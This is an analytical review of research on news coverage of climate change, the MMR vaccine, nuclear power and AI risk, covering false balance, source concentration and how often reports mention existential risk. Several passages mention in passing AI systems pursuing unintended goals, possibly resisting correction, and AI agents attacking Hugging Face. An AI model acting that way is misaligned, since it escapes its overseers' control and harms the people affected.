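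In 1988 and 1989 most articles stressed the human contribution to global warming, but balanced accounts predominated from 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attributed the change to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptical scientists becoming regular sources. Earlier articles had lacked a second side because reporters did not yet have anyone to call for it, not because the evidence was stronger in 1988.

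The study also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming, and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. The authors counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists generally agreed on immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepted their finding about the science, objected that they had confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is right, because research can establish that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between a tax, a treaty and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and on who should bear them, so giving several views on that choice is good reporting.

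Inkstain's 2005 post *The Media and Climate Change* pointed to surveys in which the American public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. The surveys cast doubt on the larger claim in *Balance as bias*, that balanced coverage helped hold back action on climate change, because the study had no data on audiences. They don't fully settle the matter, since people can believe in warming and still think scientists are evenly split over it.

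False balance was not present in every country's press. Boykoff (2007) compared American and British newspapers from 2003 to 2006. American coverage diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 and less so in the next two years, while British coverage showed no major divergence. The change in American coverage suggests that newsrooms can stop practicing false balance.

### How personalization produces a duel

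Boykoff and Boykoff (2007), in *Climate change and journalistic norms*, tried to explain the balance in climate coverage. They extended the newspaper sample to 2004, added evening news from ABC, CBS and NBC, and looked for five habits. Three affect which stories run: personalization, dramatization (a preference for crisis and conflict) and novelty. They argued that these three encourage the other two, relying on authority figures and balancing one speaker against another.

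When reporters present an issue as a conflict between people, they find a scientist for each side. Viewers see one scientist against another, even if thousands of researchers agree with the first and only a few dozen with the second. In April 1990, for instance, ABC told viewers that scientists were "still debating whether it's even happening" and showed clips of Michael Oppenheimer arguing with Patrick Michaels, a prominent climate sceptic. The segment could mislead viewers about how scientific opinion was divided even if neither man said anything false.

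Politicians also supplied drama. Much of the coverage in the early 1990s focused on John Sununu, White House chief of staff, who ran a simplified climate model on his office computer. President George H. W. Bush called him "plankton man" for his belief that the oceans would absorb the excess heat. The study describes this coverage as a distraction from the roots of the problem, which seems a bit harsh. Sununu was overruling the administration's own environmental officials, so reports on his opinions also covered how the government made policy.

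The same habits could bring a neglected subject to public notice. On one of the hottest days of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that he was 99 percent certain that warming had begun, and coverage rose sharply. The IPCC's 1995 assessment carried more authority than any one scientist's statement could, but it appeared during a slow period for climate news. Its language was cautious, and such reports had begun to seem routine. Boykoff and Boykoff conceded that without the disputes between scientists, there would probably have been even less coverage.

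Films also prompted coverage of climate change. In May 2004, the CBS evening news used the release of the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* for a segment on global warming. The segment presented the subject as another argument between two sides, cutting between scenes from the film, remarks by President George W. Bush and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and a speech in which Senator James Inhofe wondered whether man-made warming was a hoax.

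This study is weaker evidence on personalization than its predecessor. It relies mostly on examples, so it gives little idea of what share of stories were personalized. The coders agreed 96 percent of the time, but if nearly every story contained some personalization, much of that agreement could be due to chance. If 95 percent of stories did, for example, 96 percent agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.58.

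### Who gets the attention

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, counted whose names appeared in articles rather than coding what the articles said. They searched about 100,000 English-language media articles for the names of 386 climate contrarians, people who publicly oppose the scientific consensus, and the 386 most cited scientists in a database of about 200,000 climate papers. Only 224 of the contrarians had published a paper in the database, so the researchers repeated the comparison with those 224 and the 224 most cited scientists.

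| Articles mentioning them | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 386 in each group, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published people in each group, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 published people in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The study's most quotable result, that contrarians got 49 percent more coverage, comes from the top row. Scientists led by 38 percent in the bottom row, which is the fairer comparison for judging professional journalism. Most of the contrarians' advantage came from blogs and smaller sites and from people who had never published on the subject.

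The way the researchers chose the groups also favored the contrarians. They took the contrarians' names from keynote speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, which opposes the consensus, from people who wrote a rival to the IPCC's report, and from profiles on DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation. Many of these people were on the list because they sought publicity, while the scientists were chosen because other scientists cited them, and some may never have wanted to talk to a reporter. The researchers also counted an article that refutes a contrarian the same as one that promotes him.

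The finding that coverage was concentrated on a few scientists is less vulnerable to these problems. Although all the scientists were among the most cited in their field, at least half appeared in five articles or fewer, while the best known appeared in more than a thousand. A reader who followed the subject closely would have kept seeing the same few names.

Fame brings attention to a person's views whatever they are, including those of climate contrarians. Skeptical Science's *Climate contrarians are more celebrity than scientist* describes research by Maxwell Boykoff and Shawn Olson on contrarians whose public prominence far exceeded their scientific credibility.

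The main study of celebrities from outside science is Boykoff and Goodman's *Conspicuous redemption* (2009), which tracked newspaper coverage of celebrities and climate change in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain. Boykoff's lecture slides, *Climate Politics & Policy* (2012), list the 13 newspapers, which the study followed from 1987 to 2006. The slides also sort the celebrities into types, including actors, athletes, musicians, business leaders and public intellectuals such as Al Gore.

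Boykoff and Goodman thought celebrities might bring new people into the debate, but worried that portraying a celebrity as a "heroic individual" would steer attention towards individual action. If a film star urges fans to fly less, for example, the fans may think less about energy policy. This worry applies less to AI, because a household can do very little about misalignment. A count of articles also doesn't show whether celebrity had any effect beyond producing more articles.

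### One doctor and the vaccine scare

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, suggesting a link between autism and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Other researchers looked for the link and found none, and the journalist Brian Deer spent years exposing misconduct in Wakefield's research. The journal eventually retracted the paper, and in 2010 Wakefield lost his medical licence.

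Health officials accused the press of favouring people who believed in a link between vaccines and autism. According to *Questions of Accuracy and Balance* (2008), a conference abstract by Christopher Clarke of Cornell University, nobody had checked this systematically. Clarke analysed American and British newspapers from 1998 to 2006. *Sticking with the truth* (2013), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that 60 percent of the British articles he studied on the subject were "balanced", compared with 49 percent of the American ones. Among articles that gave only one view, the British ones were more likely to support the link and the American ones to reject it.

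Clarke's "balanced" category included articles that gave neither view as well as those that gave both. An article about vaccine supplies that mentions the controversy without discussing either view is not an example of false balance. The 60 percent is therefore an upper limit on how much British coverage set the two views side by side. An experiment that Clarke later ran with Graham Dixon suggests that articles presenting both views can mislead people.

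A British study, Speers and Lewis's *Journalists and jabs*, came closer to connecting coverage with belief. They collected 521 television, radio and newspaper stories on the vaccine between 28 January and 15 September 2002, and interviewed more than 1,000 people that April and about 1,000 more in October.

The alleged link with autism appeared in 70 percent of the stories, but Wakefield appeared in only a quarter, and in just 12 percent of those in The Sun and The Mirror. His claim was often repeated without his name, and most people who read it could not tell from the story that it had come mainly from one doctor. This complicates the case against personalization, because readers lose a cue to the claim's source when a report mentions only "fears over a link with autism" and doesn't name the lone scientist behind it.

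Other people gave the story its human interest. About a third of the reports mentioned the prime minister, Tony Blair, who would not say whether his baby son Leo had had the vaccine. Reporters also quoted parents, because so few medical experts would argue against the vaccine. Of these parents, 67 percent opposed it and 13 percent supported it, when about 84 percent of children were getting it. A worried mother and a scientist with population statistics may get equal airtime, but they offer different kinds of evidence.

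In April, 39 percent of interviewees thought there was equal evidence on both sides. By October the figure was 53 percent, and only 23 percent knew the evidence favoured the vaccine's supporters. The share who believed the evidence supported Wakefield had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. People had apparently come to think the matter was open, rather than that he was right.

More than half of the stories had appeared by the end of February, so the belief that the evidence was equal on both sides was still growing after coverage peaked. Speers and Lewis thought that people absorb the broad outline of a story and use it to fill in what they don't know. Two-thirds could name autism as the condition in question, and about as many knew that Blair considered his son's vaccination a private matter. Few knew how strong the evidence was on each side. Even reports that explained this may have left some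 people remembering only that there were two sides.

The surveys cannot prove that the news caused this, because neither took place before the February coverage and they questioned different groups of people. Those who wanted separate vaccines were more likely to think the evidence favoured Wakefield, but they could have formed that belief before making their choice or used it to justify the choice afterwards. spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008), a review of Tammy Boyce's research on the controversy, reports that most parents worried about the decision but trusted health professionals, friends and family more than the media, and had their children vaccinated.

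Epidemiologists in Philadelphia concluded that mainstream media had only a limited influence on MMR vaccination in the United States, CJR reported. They compared vaccination rates from 1995 to 2004 with news coverage and found that the rates had begun to fall years before coverage rose sharply. Refusals had risen at about the time of the original research, so some parents may have heard about it from doctors or from one another.

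Specialist science and health journalists handled most of the early coverage and, according to CJR, kept Wakefield's paper in proportion. Speers and Lewis found that by 2002, science or medical correspondents wrote only 20 percent of the stories. The subject had become a political story about a prime minister's baby, and general reporters were less likely to know that Wakefield's 1998 data concerned the measles virus and not the vaccine.

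### Nuclear power as a runaway machine

Of the three subjects, nuclear power is the closest to AI in the images people attach to it. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) studied American television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They looked for what they called packages, each made up of a central frame and the images and catchphrases that go with it.

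Until the late 1960s, the "progress" frame, in which bombs were terrible but the peaceful atom would bring prosperity, had almost no rivals in coverage of civilian nuclear power. Rival frames appeared in the 1970s. In "energy independence", reactors were a way to escape reliance on foreign oil, while "soft paths" was the case for conservation and solar power. In "not cost effective", reactors were a bad investment. In "devil's bargain", they had real benefits but would do terrible harm later. In "public accountability", the blame lay with companies that put profit first and regulators who let them.

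In the "Runaway" frame, people had released a force they did not understand and could no longer control, like a genie out of its bottle or Frankenstein's monster. Much of this could be used unchanged in a report about superintelligence. The frame is also fatalistic, because it implies that nobody can do anything about the force once it has been released.

Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how the critical packages of public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of interpreting the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Time put the reactor on its cover under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants. Chernobyl strengthened both interpretations.

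The Fermi reactor near Detroit had also suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, but the press took very little notice. Gamson and Modigliani used the contrast to argue that the frame available at the time affects whether an accident becomes a big story. While the "progress" frame had no serious rival, a damaged reactor was seen as a technical setback.

Public opinion moved in broadly the same direction as the coverage, though the timing differed. Support for building more nuclear plants was already weakening before Three Mile Island. It dropped after the accident, recovered a little and then declined further, and opponents were in the majority by the early 1980s. Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as two systems that influence each other, and did not claim that the packages caused this shift. People also draw on personal experience and conversation, and journalists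 respond to what they think the public believes. The accident itself could also reasonably have made people more cautious about nuclear power, regardless of how the media framed it.

Polls on whether to build more nuclear plants also don't show why people object. Someone who thinks the company cut corners and someone who thinks nuclear power is beyond human control will both answer no, but only the first may change their mind if the government appoints a tougher regulator. Polls on whether to slow down AI have the same limitation.

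### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

The closest precedent for Hinton's warnings is Carl Sagan's campaign about nuclear winter. Sagan, a Cornell astronomer and the presenter of the television series *Cosmos*, set out the idea on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes the cover, which showed the Earth half in grey shadow with the words "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?"

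The headline was as alarming as any about AI, but Sagan explained clearly how the disaster would happen. Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, smoke would block the sun, temperatures would plunge and crops would fail. Readers could repeat these steps to others, and scientists could test each one. Sagan was famous and the magazine was mass-market, but the article still gave a proper explanation, perhaps because he wrote it himself.

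Carl Sagan's celebrity was part of the coverage from the start. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* introduced him as "Cornell Astronomer and TV Personality". It also quoted Randall Kehler of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, who was pleased that nobody could dismiss the study as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists". Kehler valued the scientists for the credibility they gave the message, much as the Center for AI Safety later relied on its list of signatures.

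In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell describes Sagan's publicity for the nuclear winter theory as a deliberate media campaign. It opened three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, so their effects are hard to separate. According to The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, the theory made front pages around the world before fading from public view. Coverage faded even though the weapons remained, as climate coverage did between summits.

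This evidence is historical. It doesn't show how many reports explained the smoke or how many readers understood it.

Sagan also made a poor forecast, as Hinton did about radiologists. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could damage harvests across much of South Asia. On television he debated the physicist S. Fred Singer, who expected the smoke to stay low and wash out fairly quickly. The effects turned out to be mostly regional, so Singer's forecast was more accurate. But Singer was also one of the best-known climate contrarians of the 1990s, and his accuracy on Kuwait would have been a poor reason for an editor to trust him on global warming.

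### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Balance as bias* measured bias as the distance between coverage and the scientific consensus. That works when there is a consensus, as there was on the safety of the MMR vaccine and increasingly on the cause of global warming. There is no consensus on existential risk from AI, so an article that quotes both Hinton and LeCun is reporting a real disagreement. It would be a mistake to call this false balance or to treat the 53 percent figure as a measure of the same fault in AI news.

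The duel is still a poor format. Readers cannot learn from two quotations whether the rest of the field is evenly split, leans to one side or mostly has no firm opinion. Often they cannot learn what the two people disagree about either. Two researchers may both accept that the boat in the lagoon pursued the wrong goal, and that companies shouldn't release systems they cannot control, but disagree on whether future systems will resist correction.

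A better rule, from Inkstain's post on climate coverage, is that the media should not treat all aspects of the subject alike, because on some "agreement is strong" and others deserve a debate. For AI, journalists would report as fact that training can produce a system with unintended goals, since researchers have observed this. They would report the probability of extinction as disputed. What governments should do is a political choice, which scientists can inform but not settle.

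The famous dissenters also differed in what they disputed. Climate contrarians played down a danger that most experts accepted, while Wakefield warned of a vaccine risk that most experts rejected. Hinton is warning of a danger that experts disagree about, and he has far better credentials in his field than most contrarians had in theirs. Neither trusting alarms nor ignoring mavericks would have worked for both climate and vaccines, and there is no reason to expect either to work for AI.

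Nuclear reporters could investigate accidents by visiting a damaged plant, asking who had designed the valves and finding out what the operators knew. For a long time AI reporters had no accidents to investigate, so coverage of Hawking's warning had to rely on the man himself. This difference has become smaller since the Hugging Face attack. The Fermi reactor case suggests that such an incident won't automatically teach the public about misalignment, because an editor with no frame for it can run it as another hacking story.

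The finding about repetition probably applies best to AI, since it does not depend on whether experts agree. People in Britain came to associate MMR with autism, and learned that the prime minister had a baby, because they heard both constantly. If reports keep mentioning rogue AI alongside criminals and terrorists, readers may well come to associate them too, even if the article explains the subject carefully further down. The vaccine surveys make this plausible, but they did not test it for AI.

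A false alarm like the MMR scare can also make people too quick to dismiss later warnings. CJR describes a Finnish researcher who suspected that Pandemrix, a flu vaccine, was linked to an outbreak of narcolepsy in children. Colleagues ridiculed the idea for months before other studies confirmed it, and some scientists told the reporter Kate Kelland that Wakefield's false alarm had made them slower to believe reports of side effects. Few American or British journalists covered the story. Most colleagues doubted both researchers at first, so a reporter could not have told the two warnings apart by counting supporters. Reading the original papers to see what each researcher had measured would have been more useful, but Speers and Lewis complained that journalists rarely did this with Wakefield's.

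## Who speaks in news about AI

Many reporters who cover AI cannot judge a technical paper, so they ask somebody what it means. Researchers in several countries have counted whom these reporters name in their stories. In every count, people and companies that build or sell AI get a large share of the space. It is less certain that a handful of individuals dominate the coverage, because the result depends on which names the researchers included.

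### British coverage before ChatGPT

Later researchers keep citing figures from 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a team at Oxford University examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, with products ranging from running shoes to sex robots.

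Industry also supplied 33 percent of the sources, nearly twice as many as academia and six times as many as government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. The press release described the 33 percent as a share of articles, but the researchers later called it a share of unique sources. These shares can differ widely, since one article may quote an executive and three professors.

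Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Reporters may have mentioned him because he ran a company working on self-driving cars, because he had given money for AI safety research, or because he reliably provided alarming quotes, and the figure does not distinguish between these reasons.

Much of the AI in the news in 2018 was part of a product, so the seller was an obvious source for reporters. The study is good evidence about technology reporting in that period, but poor evidence about whom reporters call when they cover warnings of extinction.

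### The academics whom reporters name

The same team then studied academics, whom readers might expect to be independent of the companies. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), they used Google Scholar, which counts citations, to find the 150 most cited scholars in Britain and the 150 in the United States who had a university email address and listed AI or a closely related specialism. They then searched a database of 34 British and 80 American news outlets for mentions of these scholars in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019.

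| | British scholars | American scholars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten most mentioned: share of news mentions | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Ten most mentioned: share of citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited: share of news mentions | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Ten most cited: share of citations | 27.4% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with no news mentions | 61.7% | 56.0% |

Only 12 of the 300 scholars had more than 30 mentions each, and those 12 accounted for 64 percent of the total. Two of them were philosophers rather than computer scientists, and nine had strong ties to industry.

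The researchers found no relation between a person's academic citations and their mentions in the news. But all 300 people were already among the most cited in their country, so the result doesn't show that reporters ignore academic standing. A comparison with ordinary AI lecturers might well have shown that reporters prefer eminent scholars.

A tie to industry was the strongest predictor of mentions. The 49 scholars who had one made up 16 percent of the sample and got 65 percent of the mentions. After accounting for citations, field, gender and length of career, the researchers' statistical model estimated that scholars with industry ties got about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. In simple averages from the same data, they got roughly eight times as many in Britain and eleven times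 as many in the United States.

Companies use press offices to bring their researchers to reporters' attention. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. But companies had also been hiring prominent academics, often letting them keep a university post. "Every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind," one journalist complained, with some exaggeration. The researchers acknowledged that fame may have led to the industry job rather than resulted from it.

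Only 18 of the 300 scholars were women, and they got nearly 7 percent of the mentions, close to their 6 percent share of the sample. The eight women in the American sample got 11.4 percent of its mentions, while the ten in the British sample got 1.4 percent. With so few women, one or two well-known names could account for the whole difference.

The sample probably left out the best-known scientists who speak about AI risk, since Hinton and Bengio worked at Canadian universities and Hawking was not an AI specialist. It also covered only academics, who made up about 17 percent of the sources in the 2018 study of British coverage, so the ten who received three-quarters of the mentions in this sample were a much smaller share of all sources in AI news.

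### Why reporters return to the same people

The British technology journalists whom the Reuters Institute interviewed gave mostly practical reasons for relying on familiar sources. New sources take time to find and may not say anything usable. One journalist said that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well and stick with that person for perhaps too long. Several journalists at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets, which encouraged them to return to subjects that had drawn readers before.

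Some reporters also took quotes from press releases or other publications. A tabloid reporter described rewriting information someone else had gathered as "bridging the line with stealing". One interview can therefore produce mentions in a dozen publications that never spoke to the scientist. The New York Times interview with Hinton spread this way when he left Google. A count of mentions therefore reflects this copying as well as reporters' decisions about whom to call.

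### Bengio and Hinton in Canada

In *Entraîner l'actualité*, a study of Canadian news coverage, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to pick out the names in 7,244 articles about AI published between 2012 and 2021 by four newspapers and the magazine Maclean's. They also interviewed 14 journalists. Computer scientists were the main group of experts in the coverage. Hinton appeared more often in English-language publications and Bengio in French-language ones.

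In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, a research summary for general readers, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. They thought reporters relied too heavily on a few computer scientists and neglected social scientists. But if the 344 articles came from the same collection, Bengio appeared in less than 5 percent of it.

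One of the journalists asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". That is a good reason to ask a computer scientist how a system works, but a weaker reason to ask whether anyone should build it. Another said there was "only room for so much depth about technical issues". Together, the answers suggest that reporters chose scientists for their technical knowledge and then had little space to print it. Dandurand and his co-authors found that the scientists rarely discussed technical details and used the attention to shape expectations of what AI would become.

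The authors also argued that these scientists had a personal stake in AI's success. Many held positions in organizations that promoted AI or divided their time between publicly funded laboratories and large technology companies. The authors wrote that in interviews, Bengio, Hinton and fellow computer scientist Joëlle Pineau "advocate for the development and deployment of AI". The newspapers mentioned Hawking more than any other critic, but only 71 times.

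The article came out on 20 April 2023, eleven days before Hinton went public with his warning. It noted that Bengio had already signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. More recently, the complaint has been the opposite. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, quoted an interviewee who said Bengio and Hinton were primarily responsible for a negative story about AI that was slowing its adoption in Canada. Software that counts names would not have detected any of this change.

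In Chile, companies were prominent too. Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025), in *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, analysed nearly 7,000 articles published in four newspapers between 2008 and 2023. International names were highly visible, and most belonged to American technology companies. For the years before December 2019, the researchers' database included only the conservative El Mercurio, so the earlier results describe that paper rather than the Chilean press.

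### Newspapers after ChatGPT

The clearest evidence that news about AI quotes many different people comes from a German study. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar systems, published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. It counted only people whom an article quoted, directly or indirectly, about these systems. Of the 1,247 appearances, Musk had 33 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had 32, less than 3 percent each. Only 17 percent of the people quoted appeared in more than one article.

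People from business made up 30.1 percent of appearances, people from science 29.8 percent and people from politics 12 percent. From July to September 2023, about half of the business people spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it, rather than to promote an AI product.

The British and German findings appear to conflict mostly because the studies measured different things. Oxford's 77 percent is a share of the mentions of 150 academics the researchers had listed in advance, while the German percentages are shares of everybody quoted. A few academics can receive most of the mentions of academics and still be a small share of the people quoted in the news.

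Lüders and her co-authors also sorted speakers by what they knew. About 41 percent of the experts had the skills to build AI systems, and about 25 percent assessed the ethics and consequences, a broad group that included the novelist John Grisham. Only about 20 percent were there to explain how the technology works, which suggests that readers heard little from the people best placed to describe misalignment.

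The researchers' classifications may exaggerate that shortage. They generally counted employees of AI companies as builders because of their jobs, so even a company scientist who explained well how a system learns the wrong goal would probably have been counted as one. Agreement between coders on the type of expert also fell below an alpha of 0.80, and the researchers treated these results as tentative.

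Industry had a much larger share in the New York Times. Barakat (2024) examined a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, 61 percent worked in that industry and 3.5 percent in civil society organizations. Barakat did not give the number of articles, so it is hard to tell how much a few big stories affected these percentages. The leading AI companies are also American, so an American newspaper has more reason to report on their lawsuits, products and appointments than a regional paper in Stuttgart has.

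Barakat also objected to the paper's use of the word "expert". Articles called people in the industry "AI experts", but one described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat took this as a hint that real expertise lay inside the companies. Readers can also take the phrase as a compliment, because it means the professor does not work for the company in the story.

Both counts end in spring 2024, before Hinton won the Nobel Prize and well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Coverage in autumn 2026 often began with a senator or a chief executive, but that observation comes from a few prominent stories rather than a count.

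### Developers and the tone of a story

Counting speakers is more useful if articles with different speakers also differ in what they say. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) looked for such a difference in 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Coders judged whether each article stressed the benefits of AI or its costs.

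Extravagant promises were rare in this last year before ChatGPT, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. Articles that stressed benefits still outnumbered those that stressed drawbacks, 46 percent to 37 percent. The balance depended greatly on who appeared in the article.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Stressed benefits | Stressed costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
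| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People invested in it and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The people "invested" in a product included university researchers describing systems they were developing themselves. An academic post therefore did not guarantee that a source was independent of the product, much as the British team had found when it looked at industry ties.

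These figures do not prove that developers made the coverage more favourable. A report on a new product will probably quote its maker and focus on what the product can do, while a report on a biased algorithm may do neither. The Wall Street Journal, the most positive of the three papers, also published nearly half of the articles.

Some reporters compensated for a narrow choice of sources by raising their own objections. Among articles whose only sources had a stake in the subject, 38 percent of those in the New York Times still stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7 percent in the Journal. The sample is small, with only 52 such articles across the three papers, but it suggests that a reporter who knows the subject can sometimes challenge a source without interviewing another.

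The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study that rejected the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found a good deal of uncertainty in the coverage about where AI was heading, but very little doubt that it was coming. Magalhães thought this served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the way companies were developing and introducing AI.

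Few of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read mentioned a threat to humanity, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Their results therefore concern ordinary AI news, in which the person with a stake usually has a product or a research project to promote. Someone who warns about extinction may instead have a stake in a cause or an organization, as most of the people who wrote the 2014 article in the Independent did.

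### When a few voices are enough

Relying on a few sources is not a mistake in itself. The New Yorker's profile of one man, Hinton, did better at explaining the mechanism to readers than the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which had a long and varied list of signatories.

Quoting more people does not necessarily add opinions to an article. Six executives may all share one view of regulation, while Hinton and LeCun alone disagree about whether AI could take over. Some added speakers make coverage worse, as when reporters quoted a climate contrarian to oppose a scientist.

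The main risk of relying on a few voices is that one person's mistake can appear throughout the coverage. Another deep learning researcher might have made Hinton's mistake about radiologists, but a radiologist or a hospital manager would have been more likely to catch it. This is the best argument for including social scientists, who are missing from Canadian coverage. They could explain aspects of institutions and work that computer scientists often don't know about, although they would be less helpful in explaining how a system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

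A company scientist may play down AI's risks to protect the business, but the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Critics sometimes suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they make the companies' products seem very powerful. Vicsek and her co-authors use the term "doomsday hype" for coverage that combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe.

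Leaving out industry scientists would also remove some of the best evidence. OpenAI's researchers, for example, were the obvious people to explain the boat experiment. If a reporter quotes them and says who pays them, readers can give more weight to their account of the experiment than to their opinion on whether the government should regulate OpenAI.

### What the counts leave out

In a count of names, a mention in the headline usually has the same weight as one in the thirtieth paragraph, even though many readers will see only the headline. An article about the superintelligence statement could have mentioned Prince Harry and Stuart Russell once each and still been remembered by most people as being about Harry. The Canadian software counted names whether or not the person had said anything, so it could not distinguish an interview with Bengio from a passing reference to his laboratory.

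Mention counts also don't measure tone. An article that explains Hinton's argument and one that mocks it each add one to his total, just as refutations of climate contrarians added to theirs. The German study avoided part of this problem by counting only people quoted in articles, but it did not record whether the reporter found them convincing.

Most of this research covers newspapers, magazines and their websites. Television, radio and podcasts are harder to search, and they may well rely on fewer speakers, since the British journalist thought broadcasters were especially likely to keep using a good talker. A podcast can give a single guest two hours, which focuses attention on one person but leaves plenty of time for an explanation. A count of newspaper articles would miss Huang's podcast conversation about Hinton and include only the reports that repeated parts of it.

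## Which AI risks the news reports, and whether it separates misuse from misalignment

Existential risk makes up 7 percent in one study of the dangers that appear in AI news and 28 percent in another. The figures differ mostly because they are shares of different things. No study shows how often reporters confuse misuse with misalignment, because none used categories designed to measure this.

### How much coverage concerns existential risk

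The widest count is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which draws on 42,853 English-language articles on AI and related technologies, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each harm or risk in a sentence and sort the summaries into categories. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

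About half of those 16,312 articles reported societal risks, a broad category that includes job losses, fraud and election misinformation. A third reported legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent and environmental harm in less than 2 percent.

The 7.24 percent is a share of the articles that reported something bad about AI. It comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of everything the researchers collected. Someone who picked AI news articles at random in those years would seldom have read about extinction.

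To check the model's work, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries themselves. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, and put 38 summaries in the existential category. The model found 36 of those 38, but the researchers put about a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential in other categories, so 7.24 percent may be slightly too high. The instructions printed in the appendix also mistakenly give "existential threats" the definition of another category, which concerns unequal access to AI. If the model received that wording, it evidently classified summaries by the category's name rather than the definition.

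In Spain, existential risk was the AI risk that digital news outlets mentioned most often. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, searched for the word *riesgo* (risk) in 2,705 texts about AI from six outlets, covering the first year after the launch of ChatGPT (December 2022 to November 2023). They found 878 passages about the risks of AI, 547 of which identified who or what was in danger. The largest group of these concerned risks to "civilisation and humanity" (152 passages, or 27.7 percent), followed closely by risks to individuals.

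Searching for the word "risk" probably raised that figure. People who warn about extinction tend to call it a risk, as in "existential risk", while a report on a deepfake fraud or a round of layoffs can describe the harm without using the word. The category was also broader than extinction and included autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage.

Even if each of the 152 passages came from a different text, fewer than 6 percent of the 2,705 texts would contain one. The Spanish press may therefore have been only a little more focused on the end of humanity than the press elsewhere. The published figures also contain an error, because they show 282 passages about AI risk for El Confidencial, one of the six outlets, but only 111 containing the word "risk".

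*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with articles from the six months after, drawn from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The researchers used software to find sentences that mentioned AI and used the language of danger. Two of them then independently read a random sample of 200 sentences from each period. The table gives both readers' counts.

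| Danger from AI in the sentence | Before ChatGPT (of 200) | After ChatGPT (of 200) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 21 and 23 | 33 and 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 4 and 9 | 16 and 17 |
| Job losses | 5 and 6 | 11 and 16 |
| Particular reported cases | 0 and 6 | 7 and 11 |
| Broad or unspecified | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| All sentences presenting AI as a danger | 62 and 70 | 128 and 135 |

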